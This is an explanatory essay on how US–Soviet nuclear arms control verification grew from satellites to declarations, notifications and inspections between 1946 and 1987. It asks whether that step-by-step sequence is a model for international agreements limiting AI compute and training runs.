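# US–Soviet step-by-step verification as a model for AI agreements

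## What verification is and what a step-by-step approach claims

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether another party is keeping an agreement. Between 1972 and 1994, the United States and the Soviet Union (from the end of 1991, Russia) went from watching each other's missiles by satellite to exchanging lists of them, announcing their movements, admitting inspectors and stationing permanent monitors at missile plants. Some arms control specialists read that history as a sequence in which the two governments started with the least intrusive measures and added more intrusive ones as they gained experience. More recently, researchers have asked whether agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), especially between the United States and China, should follow the same order.

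### Evidence and judgment

A panel of government experts convened by the United Nations (2007) defined verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is meeting its obligations. Practitioners separate this into two activities: monitoring, which collects information such as photographs, declarations and inspectors' counts, and the later judgment of compliance, which governments make. Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, noted in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005) that inspection teams may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". An inspector sees one place at one time, and the judgment may depend on intelligence to which the inspector has no access.

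The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) divides verification into treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution, and calls evaluation "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". Treaty language matters because monitors need to know what they are counting. If a treaty limits warheads without defining which warheads count, they cannot check compliance, even with good satellites. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) examined disputes under three treaties and found that success in resolving them also often depended on political considerations.

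How much evidence is enough is also a political question. In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective verification", which would also catch militarily insignificant violations, because it considered tolerating any cheating politically damaging. Neither standard required certainty, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the two looked much alike in practice once officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

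### Five kinds of measure

Intrusiveness is how much access a measure gives, and so how much it may reveal beyond compliance. From least to most intrusive, the usual order is:

- National technical means: a state's own remote monitoring, such as satellites and radar, which never enters the other's territory.
- Data exchange: regular declarations of the number, type and location of the items an agreement covers.
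- Notification: a required message about a specific event, such as a missile launch or the movement of a missile between bases.
- On-site inspection: a visit by the other party's or an international body's inspectors to check declarations or suspicions.
- Continuous monitoring: inspectors or instruments that stay permanently at a site instead of visiting it.

The ranking is rough because it goes by physical access, and a measure that needs little access can still reveal a lot. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that detailed, current data on weapons can help an enemy target them. A monitor at a factory gate needs more access but may learn little except how many missiles come out. The sharper divide is between national technical means and the other four measures, which need the watched side's cooperation. Both superpowers would have flown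 their satellites with or without a treaty.

Governments sometimes adopt data exchanges or notifications to reduce secrecy or misunderstanding without limiting the weapons either side may build. When used this way, they are called confidence-building measures.

### A limit of 100 missiles

Suppose a treaty allows each of two countries 100 mobile missiles. One country declares 100, with 20 at each of five bases, but keeps another 20 in an undeclared warehouse.

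A complete ban would be easier for the other side to verify than a numerical limit. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) explains that a single sighting of a banned weapon is clear evidence of a violation. Under a limit of 100 missiles, a photograph of one does not prove a violation, because that missile may be one of the 100 allowed.

Satellites could count the missiles well if they sat in silos, which are hard to hide and stay in place. But mobile missiles move around the countryside, often under cover. Watching the factory from above helps only partly. US analysts who tried this with Soviet plants could not see them at all times, and had trouble telling vehicles that carried treaty-limited missiles from those that did not. The result is an estimated range, say 90 to 130 missiles, that is equally consistent with compliance and cheating.

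Data exchange alone doesn't expose cheating, because a country with 20 missiles hidden in a warehouse can declare only the other 100. But the declaration commits the country to specific serial numbers and locations, so any missile found elsewhere needs an explanation. Notification extends this to movement. If a satellite photographs a missile on a road on a day when nobody announced a transfer, the other side can raise the discrepancy. The 20 missiles in the warehouse never move, so notification doesn't reveal them.

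On-site inspectors can pick a base at short notice, count its twenty missiles and read the serial numbers. They would notice an extra missile or a serial number that did not belong there, so the cheating country runs a risk whenever it brings hidden missiles to a declared base for repair or training. But the inspectors will not find the warehouse, because the inspected country wrote the list of places they visit. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish the correctness of a declaration (whether the listed items are as described) from its completeness (whether anything is missing). Visits to the five declared bases test correctness. Even if inspectors find no errors on any visit, they learn nothing about the warehouse.

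Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of international nuclear inspections and found that inspections built around declared facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The states concerned nevertheless either gave up their weapon programmes or had them exposed before they had built a bomb. Paula DeSutter, who ran the US State Department's verification bureau in the mid-2000s, was describing the same limit when she told the Arms Control Association's magazine that her complaint was with "oversold on-site inspection".

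Continuous monitoring at the factory gate, by contrast, can expose the cheating without anyone finding the warehouse. If the monitors count 120 missiles leaving the plant and the country can account for only 100, 20 are missing. The method fails if the country built the extra missiles before the monitors arrived, or at a second plant that nobody knows about. Washington worried about the first possibility in the 1980s because it did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had already made.

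To enter the warehouse itself, inspectors need the right to visit undeclared sites. Such a visit is usually called a challenge inspection. According to the United Nations panel, it depends on governments being willing to request it, the location being identified in time, and inspectors arriving before the evidence is gone and getting real access once there. The location usually has to come from satellites or other intelligence, so even a very intrusive treaty depends on the least intrusive form of verification.

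Inspectors could also search at random. Fetter and Garwin propose fixing a tamper-proof tag to each permitted missile. A limit of 100 missiles then becomes a ban on untagged ones, so finding a single untagged missile proves a violation. In their example, 100 illegal missiles are scattered through a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area, and inspectors have a 20% chance of spotting any missile in the part they search. One inspection therefore has a 0.2% chance of finding a given missile and about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the hundred. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one reaches 80% within two years.

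The chance of detection depends heavily on the size of the violation. On the same assumptions, inspectors would have only a 27% chance of detecting a violation of 20 missiles within two years, and they would need about ten years to reach 80%. If the missiles are in a warehouse outside the search area, the chance is zero. Small violations are the hardest to find by searching, and they matter more as arsenals shrink, because ten hidden missiles are a much larger share of 100 than of 4,000.

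No combination of measures guarantees that every violation will be detected. The Congressional Research Service concedes that the most elaborate US–Soviet regime would not have stopped a determined effort to build and hide some extra missiles. It would have made the effort harder and riskier, since a hidden missile that needed servicing would have had to pass through a monitored site or have its own secret repair system. Baker reports no known major failure of the strongest nuclear verification systems, which is encouraging, but that record would not include violations that nobody detected.

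### The gradual-sequence thesis

People who recommend building up verification step by step usually make three claims. The historical claim is that weak measures came first. The causal claim is that the early measures made the later ones possible. The prescriptive claim is that new agreements should therefore follow the same order.

The historical claim is the easiest to check against dates. Together, Mayhew and colleagues, the Congressional Research Service, Global Zero's *From SALT to START* and the Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit* give the following for the main treaties, by year of signature:

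- 1963: Limited Test Ban Treaty
- 1968: Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons
- 1972: Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States left in 2002, and the SALT I Interim Agreement
- 1974: Threshold Test Ban Treaty
- 1976: Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty
- 1979: SALT II, never in force
- 1987: Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, ended 2019
- 1991: START I, in force from 1994 to 2009
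- 1993: START II, never in force
- 2002: Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty
- 2010: New START, in force from 2011 to 2026

The United States and the Soviet Union relied almost entirely on satellites to verify the 1972 agreements, and inspectors began work at the two countries' missile bases only under the 1987 treaty. The historical claim therefore looks broadly right up to 1991.

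The claim about the order of events can be right even if the other two claims are wrong. Fifteen years of satellite monitoring preceded the inspectors, but a new Soviet leader or a new kind of missile might have led to inspections even without the earlier treaties. Supporting the causal claim requires an explanation of how the first steps produced the later ones, and its defenders offer more than one. Baker argues that a limited first system creates legal authorities and precedents, and lets the people affected learn, while the stakes are low, that the burdens are bearable. He notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones.

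That last fact is weaker evidence than it seems, because whenever verification grows, the strongest system will nearly always follow a weaker one, whatever caused the growth. Baker's own history also includes a competing explanation. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and the shock led governments to strengthen them. In that case, the early system led to a stronger one because it had failed, which is not what people generally mean by building confidence.

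Another version of the causal claim is that each side comes to trust the other by seeing it keep its word, and so agrees to open up further. Mayhew and colleagues give this only partial support. They ran a workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers, who leaned towards starting with simple accounting and adding detail later, because a narrow agreement within reach is worth more than a comprehensive one out of reach. Their report adds that the INF Treaty, the START agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention each built on earlier frameworks. But it also says that intrusiveness did not grow linearly, and insists that parties verify in the absence of trust, though verification may eventually help to create it. The workshop shows what practitioners find sensible, but it did not test this causal claim.

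The prescriptive claim needs even more support. Even if the early treaties did open the way for the later ones, a new agreement might face different obstacles, have less time, or concern something that satellites cannot see. Missile verification could begin with satellites because silos are visible from orbit. Where remote monitoring shows little, following the same order means starting with a step that verifies little. Negotiators can also use precedents that their predecessors had to create. However, the prescription might be sound even if the causal claim is false, if weak measures are all that governments will sign at first.

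The steps also do not have to come as a single package. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed a scheme for North Korea, which has reason to fear that a full declaration of its nuclear sites would give the United States a list of targets. North Korea would first write the complete declaration but publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short string that reveals none of the contents and would no longer match if anyone altered them. The declaration has a separate sealed entry for each of 151,200 grid points across the country, recording either a site or nothing, and North Korea can open one entry without exposing the rest. If the United States suspects an undeclared site, it sends the coordinates, and North Korea proves whether the site is in the sealed declaration. If it is, inspectors can visit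 it later, when its turn comes; if not, a special inspection follows.

Under the scheme, the state commits itself to a complete account on the first day and reveals it over months or years. The US–Soviet treaties did not follow this order. The scheme does not find hidden sites, because someone still has to know which coordinates to ask about.

### What an AI agreement might limit

Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Large developers install these chips by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply them with power and cooling. A training run is the computation that produces or improves a model. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as answers or software. An agreement could limit how many chips a country holds, how large a training run may be, or what developers may let a trained model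 do. Baker gives two examples. One rule would require training to stop once a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches a set level. The other would require an independent safety auditor to approve training runs above a compute threshold in advance.

Monitors can count chips, as they can the 100 missiles, and an undeclared data centre would pose the same problem as the warehouse. But the same chip can be used for a permitted training run or a forbidden one, so a correct count does not show whether a country is complying. Also, as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, a run under the compute limit can produce a model the limit was meant to catch, so the parties would have to keep lowering it.

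## 1946 to 1979: inspection refused, satellites and declared numbers accepted

The United States and the Soviet Union adopted weak verification measures first, but the first one either country demanded was inspection, in 1946. At the time, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and neither country had a satellite.

### Inspection as an opening demand

In March 1946 a board of consultants to the US government finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for international control of atomic energy. The board expected inspection to be important but warned that it would not be enough while national governments ran their own nuclear industries. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous activities and inspect the others,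 and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of all existing bombs (all American) first and controls afterwards. Each order suited the country that proposed it. The American plan would have opened Soviet territory while the United States still had its monopoly, and the Soviet plan would have ended the monopoly before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the commission kept debating where inspectors could go and what they could measure until 1949, when the Soviet Union became a nuclear power and the commission stopped work.

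President Dwight Eisenhower made a less demanding proposal, Open Skies, at the Geneva summit of July 1955. The two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Today the proposal would count as a confidence-building measure. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed it as espionage. The Soviet Union kept far more of its military geography secret than the United States did, so it would have revealed more.

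The Antarctic Treaty, signed in December 1959 by twelve countries including both superpowers, did allow inspection. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent. Observers from the main parties may go anywhere in Antarctica at any time, enter any station and fly over the whole area. Washington and Moscow have never given each other such broad rights at home. But neither had weapons in Antarctica, so inspectors could learn nothing important there. Soviet negotiators evidently accepted inspection in principle when it did not apply to Soviet soil. Because one of the earliest agreements gave the most access, the history shows a gradual increase in access only in places where the two sides had something to hide.

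### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. A test in the atmosphere, in space or under water leaves traces that another country can detect from a distance. An underground test mainly shakes the ground, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that seismologists of the time could not always tell such a test from an earthquake. The Western governments therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

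The two sides disagreed over how many inspection visits to allow each year. Washington had at first insisted on twelve to twenty. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), sent in December 1962 and released the next month, President John F. Kennedy wrote that his negotiator had since mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev, who believed the negotiator had said two to four, had offered two or three. He told Kennedy in January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and was accepting a quota only for the sake of agreement. By April the West had lowered its figure to seven. In a joint letter, preserved in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that a gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve".

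The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to fix the quota first and leave the procedures for later, while the Western leaders would not agree to a quota until they knew what an inspection involved. Khrushchev also wanted to limit inspections to earthquake zones, but Kennedy answered that an unexplained tremor in a place without earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind. Khrushchev offered three sites for unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", but all three were outside the zones with the most earthquakes, where the Americans thought the stations would help most. According to the encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the two sides also disagreed over whether the inspected country could veto an inspection.

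Daley observes that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. An invented example shows why seismology could not settle the matter. Suppose that each year analysts cannot identify 50 tremors, and inspectors choose among them at random. If one of the 50 is a secret test, three visits have a 6% chance of finding it and seven have a 14% chance. If five are secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one is about 28% with three visits and 55% with seven. Real inspectors would do better, since they would start with the most suspicious tremors. The four extra visits clearly help, but the arithmetic cannot establish how many visits are enough.

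Khrushchev then withdrew the offer. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates his reversal to 2 July 1963, and on 15 July he repeated it in the Kremlin to the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev would no longer agree to any inspections. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared him to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

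At the same meeting, however, Khrushchev proposed letting Western inspectors staff control posts at Soviet railway junctions, airfields, ports and main roads in agreed zones, to watch for troops massing before a surprise attack. Soviet inspectors would do the same in the West. Harriman asked whether the posts would cover missile bases. Khrushchev said no, arguing that missiles stood still and could not be massed. His objection to inspection in 1963 was therefore narrower than his talk of cats implied. He would let foreigners watch for troop movements, but he would not let them near nuclear forces or let them choose where to go after an earthquake.

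The three governments settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each could check compliance with this Limited Test Ban Treaty using its own instruments, so the dispute over inspection no longer blocked an agreement. They signed the treaty on 5 August 1963 and went on testing underground. In the United States, 34 senators had already called for a ban of this kind in May, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks reproduces a cable in which Harriman guessed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist movement. If Harriman was right, growing confidence in verification had little to do with Khrushchev's decision.

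Harriman and Hailsham called the partial ban "a first step towards the comprehensive agreement". The superpowers took eleven years to agree on another limit on testing, which also avoided inspectors at weapon tests. The complete ban came only in 1996 and has never entered into force.

### Satellites, a hotline and a duty to warn

While diplomats argued about access, the United States began photographing the Soviet Union without permission. It flew U-2 aircraft over the country at high altitude from 1956 until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960. That August, the first successful Corona satellite returned film from orbit. The Soviet Union launched its own photographic satellites from 1962, and its diplomats gradually dropped their complaint that satellite photography was illegal. Within a decade of Khrushchev's refusal, each side had much of what Open Skies had offered without having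 made any concessions to get it.

Satellites, the least intrusive form of verification, arrived because engineers built them and neither government could easily stop the other from using them. No earlier agreement prepared the way. But satellites did change what a treaty could limit, because a government could now count silos from orbit without asking permission to visit them.

The two governments also made two agreements about emergencies before they first limited their missiles or exchanged any figures for them. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. On 30 September 1971 they signed an agreement on accidents, under which each would tell the other at once about an accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion or war. Each also had to give notice of planned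 missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

Neither the hotline nor the 1971 agreement provided much evidence about weapons. A government could lie over the hotline, and the launch warnings required by the 1971 agreement mainly prevented misunderstandings about those launches. But the negotiators of the 1979 missile treaty extended the duty to warn, writing a broader notification rule that included the launches the 1971 agreement already covered.

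### What the 1972 agreements accepted

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, who had replaced Khrushchev, signed the two agreements known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles. For five years, the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and limited launchers on submarines.

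According to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a State Department account, much research had gone into ways to verify such limits without entering the other side's territory. In both agreements, each side promised to check compliance with its own national technical means and not to interfere with the other's, for instance by attacking or blinding a satellite. Each also promised not to impede verification through deliberate concealment, which in practice ruled out measures such as roofing over a silo to hide work on it. Existing construction practices could continue, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under cover did not have to open its roof.

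The promises legally bound governments that had once treated overhead photography as spying not to interfere with it, and required their builders to keep some things visible. The governments still avoided the word "satellite", and Washington did not publicly admit to having photographic satellites until 1978.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also provided for a Standing Consultative Commission, which the two governments set up that December. American and Soviet officials could use it to raise apparent violations privately and ask for an explanation. The commission had no inspectors and could not rule on complaints, but it gave both sides a regular place to discuss ambiguous photographs.

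The negotiators had chosen limits that satellite cameras could check. Silos take a long time to build, and a freeze works like a ban on new ones, so a single photograph of a fresh excavation is evidence of a violation. The two sides didn't need to agree on how many launchers existed at the start. The Interim Agreement gave no figure for the ICBM launchers it froze, and each side relied on its own count of the other's.

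That choice left much of the arsenal outside verification. A satellite could count launchers but not the missiles in storage or the warheads inside a nose cone. The freeze did not cover mobile missiles, although the United States warned that it would regard their deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's aims. The largest gap was in MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. According to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, the United States had these ready about five years before the Soviet Union, and SALT I placed no restriction on them. Both sides could therefore add warheads without exceeding the permitted number of launchers. The lack of a MIRV limit had military and political causes as well as technical ones, but any limit would have been hard to check with the tools both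 sides had accepted.

### Test sites and peaceful explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks on underground nuclear testing in 1974. According to the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a US government background paper, the US government still thought that a complete ban needed some on-site inspection, and the Soviet government still disagreed. They decided to limit the size of explosions instead. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, neither side would test a weapon with a yield (explosive power) above 150 kilotons.

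Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, recalled in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the two delegations wrote the treaty in about three weeks, leaving the yield limit blank. Soviet weapons officials had wanted a sliding scale that allowed one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The diplomats dropped the idea partly because it would have required strict and complex monitoring, which their government was not prepared to accept. A single ceiling was simpler to check. It also required little sacrifice, because by Timerbaev's account both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads.

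The treaty still required each side to share data about places that had been secret. The FAS's text of the *Protocol to the Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* required each side to give the boundaries of its test sites, the rock's type, density and water content, and the coordinates of each test after it took place. For each geologically distinct testing area, each side also had to give the yield, date, time, depth and position of two past or future tests for calibration.

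The geology mattered because the same explosion shakes hard rock more than soft rock. Seismologists estimate yield with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the recorded magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the site. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site than at the American one. An analyst who applied the American constants to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of nearly 380. With two tests of different known yields, the analyst could in principle work out both constants for that site, so calibration data were more useful to the other side than a map.

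Even with good data, neither side could predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. The treaty's limit was a precise number, but this allowance left room for argument about what was slight.

The 1974 treaty did not cover nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Soviet Union had a large programme of them, for purposes such as stimulating oil fields and digging underground storage, and eventually carried out 124. The Americans had given up on similar projects after a last explosion in 1973. A nuclear explosive for digging a canal hardly differs from a bomb, so a country could pass off a weapon test as a construction project. The negotiators never found a physical way to tell the two apart and went by location instead. Any explosion at a declared test site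 counted as a weapon test, and peaceful explosions had to take place somewhere else.

This rule created a problem for verification because, away from the test sites, there were no calibration tests and little knowledge of the rock through which the seismic waves would travel. A further year and a half of talks produced the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 28 May 1976. At the signing, President Gerald Ford said the treaty was the first to provide extensive arrangements for on-site observation of underground nuclear explosions, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

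The treaty kept the 150-kiloton limit for any single explosion, but allowed a group of explosions, fired within seconds of one another, to total up to 1.5 megatons. If the group's planned total exceeded 150 kilotons, the host had to admit the other side's observers, who would measure each explosion separately. Between 100 and 150 kilotons, observers came only if both governments thought them useful. Below 100 kilotons, the other side received only data and notifications.

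The text in NTI's *PNE Treaty* (1976) sets out in detail what the observers could do. For an explosion large enough to require them, the host had to give the purpose, place, date and yield at least 180 days before lowering the explosives into the ground, and geological data at least 60 days before. The observers could arrive 20 days before the lowering began. They could examine rock samples, check that the surroundings fitted the stated purpose, and watch the crew lower each explosive and seal the hole. They could measure yield without relying on distant seismographs, using cables in the same hole that recorded how fast the shock wave travelled through the rock. For total yields above 500 kilotons, they could also set up a local seismic network.

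Other rules protected the host's secrets. The visitors could not see inside the canister holding the explosive, read documents about its design or approach the firing equipment. If they wanted a photograph, the host's staff took it with an instant camera that the visitors had brought, and both sides received a copy. Visitors who used their own measuring equipment had to send one complete set for the host to study months in advance, and later two identical sets in sealed containers. The host chose which set the visitors would use and could keep the other for up to 30 days after the explosion, so anyone who hid a spying device in the equipment risked the host finding it in the spare. These rules were a much more practical answer to Khrushchev's fear of spying than Harriman's suggestion of a man in the room.

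But the access covered very little. Timerbaev puts the larger Soviet peaceful explosions at 80 to 140 kilotons, below the level at which observers became compulsory. Weapon tests of the same size stayed closed to observers. Moscow conceded on-site observation in return for the freedom to continue a civil programme. The concession was real, since the protocol settled for the first time how foreign inspectors might work beside a nuclear explosive, but it was not evidence that four years of satellite monitoring had made the Soviet military willing to accept inspectors.

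### Declared numbers in SALT II

In 1972 each side could keep its figures to itself. That became harder under SALT II, which Brezhnev and President Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, because the treaty set equal ceilings. Both sides needed an agreed starting count to know how much the other had to dismantle. Each could have a combined total of up to 2,400 ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 in 1981, with lower ceilings within that total for systems with MIRVs.

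The documents in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* include an agreed data base for 1 November 1978 and a declaration by each government for the day of signature. The June 1979 declarations contained these figures:

| Category | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---:|---:|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| ICBM launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
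| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Submarine launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total (ICBM and submarine launchers, bombers) | 2,283 | 2,504 |

On these figures, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers to reach the 1981 ceiling, and the United States 33. Officials would update the numbers at each regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission and report at least twice a year on what they had dismantled.

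This was the simplest form of data exchange. The declarations listed no locations, serial numbers, stored missiles or warheads. In the example of the 100 missiles, a country would declare "100" without naming the five bases. A false total would still have been risky, because satellites could count most of these launchers. The declarations added little to what each side already knew about the other, but from then on neither could dispute its own baseline.

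The negotiators also wrote counting rules for things that satellites could not see. Once a country had tested a type of launcher with a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted as MIRVed, whatever was inside. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, the Soviet silos with single-warhead missiles looked too much like the others from above, so all of them counted. Neither side could put more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type, which limited the largest Soviet missile to ten. The treaty's presumptions let analysts rely on photographs and test flights instead of inspections, though they sometimes led to overcounting.

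For aircraft, the two sides agreed to build in visible differences. A bomber type did not count as a heavy bomber if it had external features, observable by the other side's national technical means, showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union promised to add such features to 31 tanker aircraft within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The treaty thus began to require each side to help the other verify by satellite, whereas SALT I had only required it not to interfere.

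Each side also had to announce its ICBM launches in advance, except for single launches from a test range or missile field that would stay within national territory. This exception favoured the Soviet Union, whose test missiles usually flew from Kazakhstan or northern Russia to Kamchatka, all within Soviet territory, while American ones flew from California out over the Pacific. If two or more missiles would be in the air at once, the side launching them had to give notice wherever they landed.

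The hardest rule to apply concerned telemetry, the radio measurements that a missile sends to the ground during a test, which each side intercepted from the other. The treaty allowed only one new type of ICBM, and a change of more than 5% in a missile's length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the load it can deliver) made it a new type. Photographs could not show a missile's weight, so analysts worked out much of this from telemetry, and a country could hide a change by encrypting the signals. The negotiators agreed that either side could encrypt except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". But only the side that was testing knew for certain what an encrypted channel contained, so the other could complain that it was being denied relevant data but could not easily prove it.

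Some promises came with almost no means of verification. The Soviet Union promised not to produce, test or deploy a missile that Americans called the SS-16, or even to make its third stage. Satellites would have had a reasonable chance of detecting flight tests, but they could not detect a rocket stage inside a factory, and the treaty gave nobody the right to enter one.

### Signed but not ratified

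In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give notice of some missile launches, and in 1976 they agreed on paper to admit observers. They did not declare the size of their strategic forces until 1979. Even in this early period, then, the agreements were not signed in the usual order of increasing intrusiveness, which runs from satellites to data exchange, then notifications, then inspection.

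The step-by-step model fits what the two sides did somewhat better than what they wrote into the treaties. They declared their strategic weapons numbers on the day of signature, without waiting for ratification. The 1974 treaty's protocol, however, made most of the test-site data due only when the parties exchanged ratifications, and the 1976 treaty's rules on observers could not operate before that treaty entered into force. Both treaties entered into force only in December 1990. The last Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion was in 1988, the same year as the Joint Verification Experiment at the two countries' weapon test sites, so the elaborate 1976 procedures were never applied to a peaceful explosion.

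SALT II never entered into force. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. Both governments still said they would keep to its terms as long as the other did, and the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* says the American commitment ended in 1986. Arms control in these years thus depended on restraint that either side could drop without breaking a treaty in force.

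Verification was again partly what held up the two testing treaties, though this time the resistance came from Washington. Timerbaev recalls that the US Senate found the monitoring provisions, including those for observers, insufficient. The two sides observed the 150-kiloton limit anyway and quietly queried each other's tests. A list he kept from 1985 shows 13 American inquiries since 1976 and eight Soviet ones since 1978. He attributes many of them to geology, because the hard rock at Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, produced stronger signals than the rock in Nevada. Doubt about the tests was one reason the two governments had not ratified the treaties. The calibration data from the 1974 protocol would have removed some of that doubt, but neither government had to hand over its data until both had ratified.

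## 1980 to 1994: inspectors and permanent monitors arrive

The United States and the Soviet Union signed no new treaty limiting nuclear weapons for more than eight years after SALT II. They signed the next one in December 1987, and within seven months they had inspectors at each other's missile bases and monitors at each other's factories.

In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union quarrelled over missiles that SALT had left out. The Soviet SS-20 was a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, just below the 5,500 at which SALT II classed a missile as intercontinental. In December 1979 NATO decided to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983, and to negotiate in the meantime. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this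 class. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on 23 November 1983, and the two sides did not negotiate about these weapons in 1984. Talks on longer-range missiles stopped too. Both resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

Satellites kept taking photographs throughout the quarrel, and American and Soviet officials kept meeting in the Standing Consultative Commission. But after more than a decade, these older measures had not yet led to more intrusive verification.

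### Access without a weapons treaty

Private scientists were the first Americans to run seismic stations near a Soviet nuclear test site. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up stations near both countries' test sites. In July American seismologists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk site, and later added two more stations in the region.

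The stations did not verify any limit. The Soviet Union had suspended testing in August 1985, so at first there were no nuclear explosions to record. When it resumed testing in February 1987, it made the Americans switch off their instruments during tests. They could study the background noise and the way seismic waves travelled through the local rock, which was useful for estimating Soviet yields. The arrangement also went further than the three unmanned stations that Khrushchev had offered.

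Governments took the next step in September 1986, when the United States, Canada and 33 European countries, including the Soviet Union, adopted the Stockholm Document, a set of confidence-building measures for large military exercises. According to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), an official history of the US inspection agency, a country had to announce such exercises 42 days ahead. Another country could then demand an inspection by four officers, and the host had no right to refuse. The rules limited the number of inspections, and only five took place in 1987. The United States carried out one of them, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in late August.

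The duty to admit the Stockholm inspectors was the first inspection duty to take effect on Soviet soil that Moscow could not refuse. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later called its acceptance a "historical threshold". Four officers at an announced exercise learned nothing about nuclear missiles, however, and Moscow had long been more flexible about the kind of inspection they carried out. Their job was much the same as that of the control posts Khrushchev proposed in 1963.

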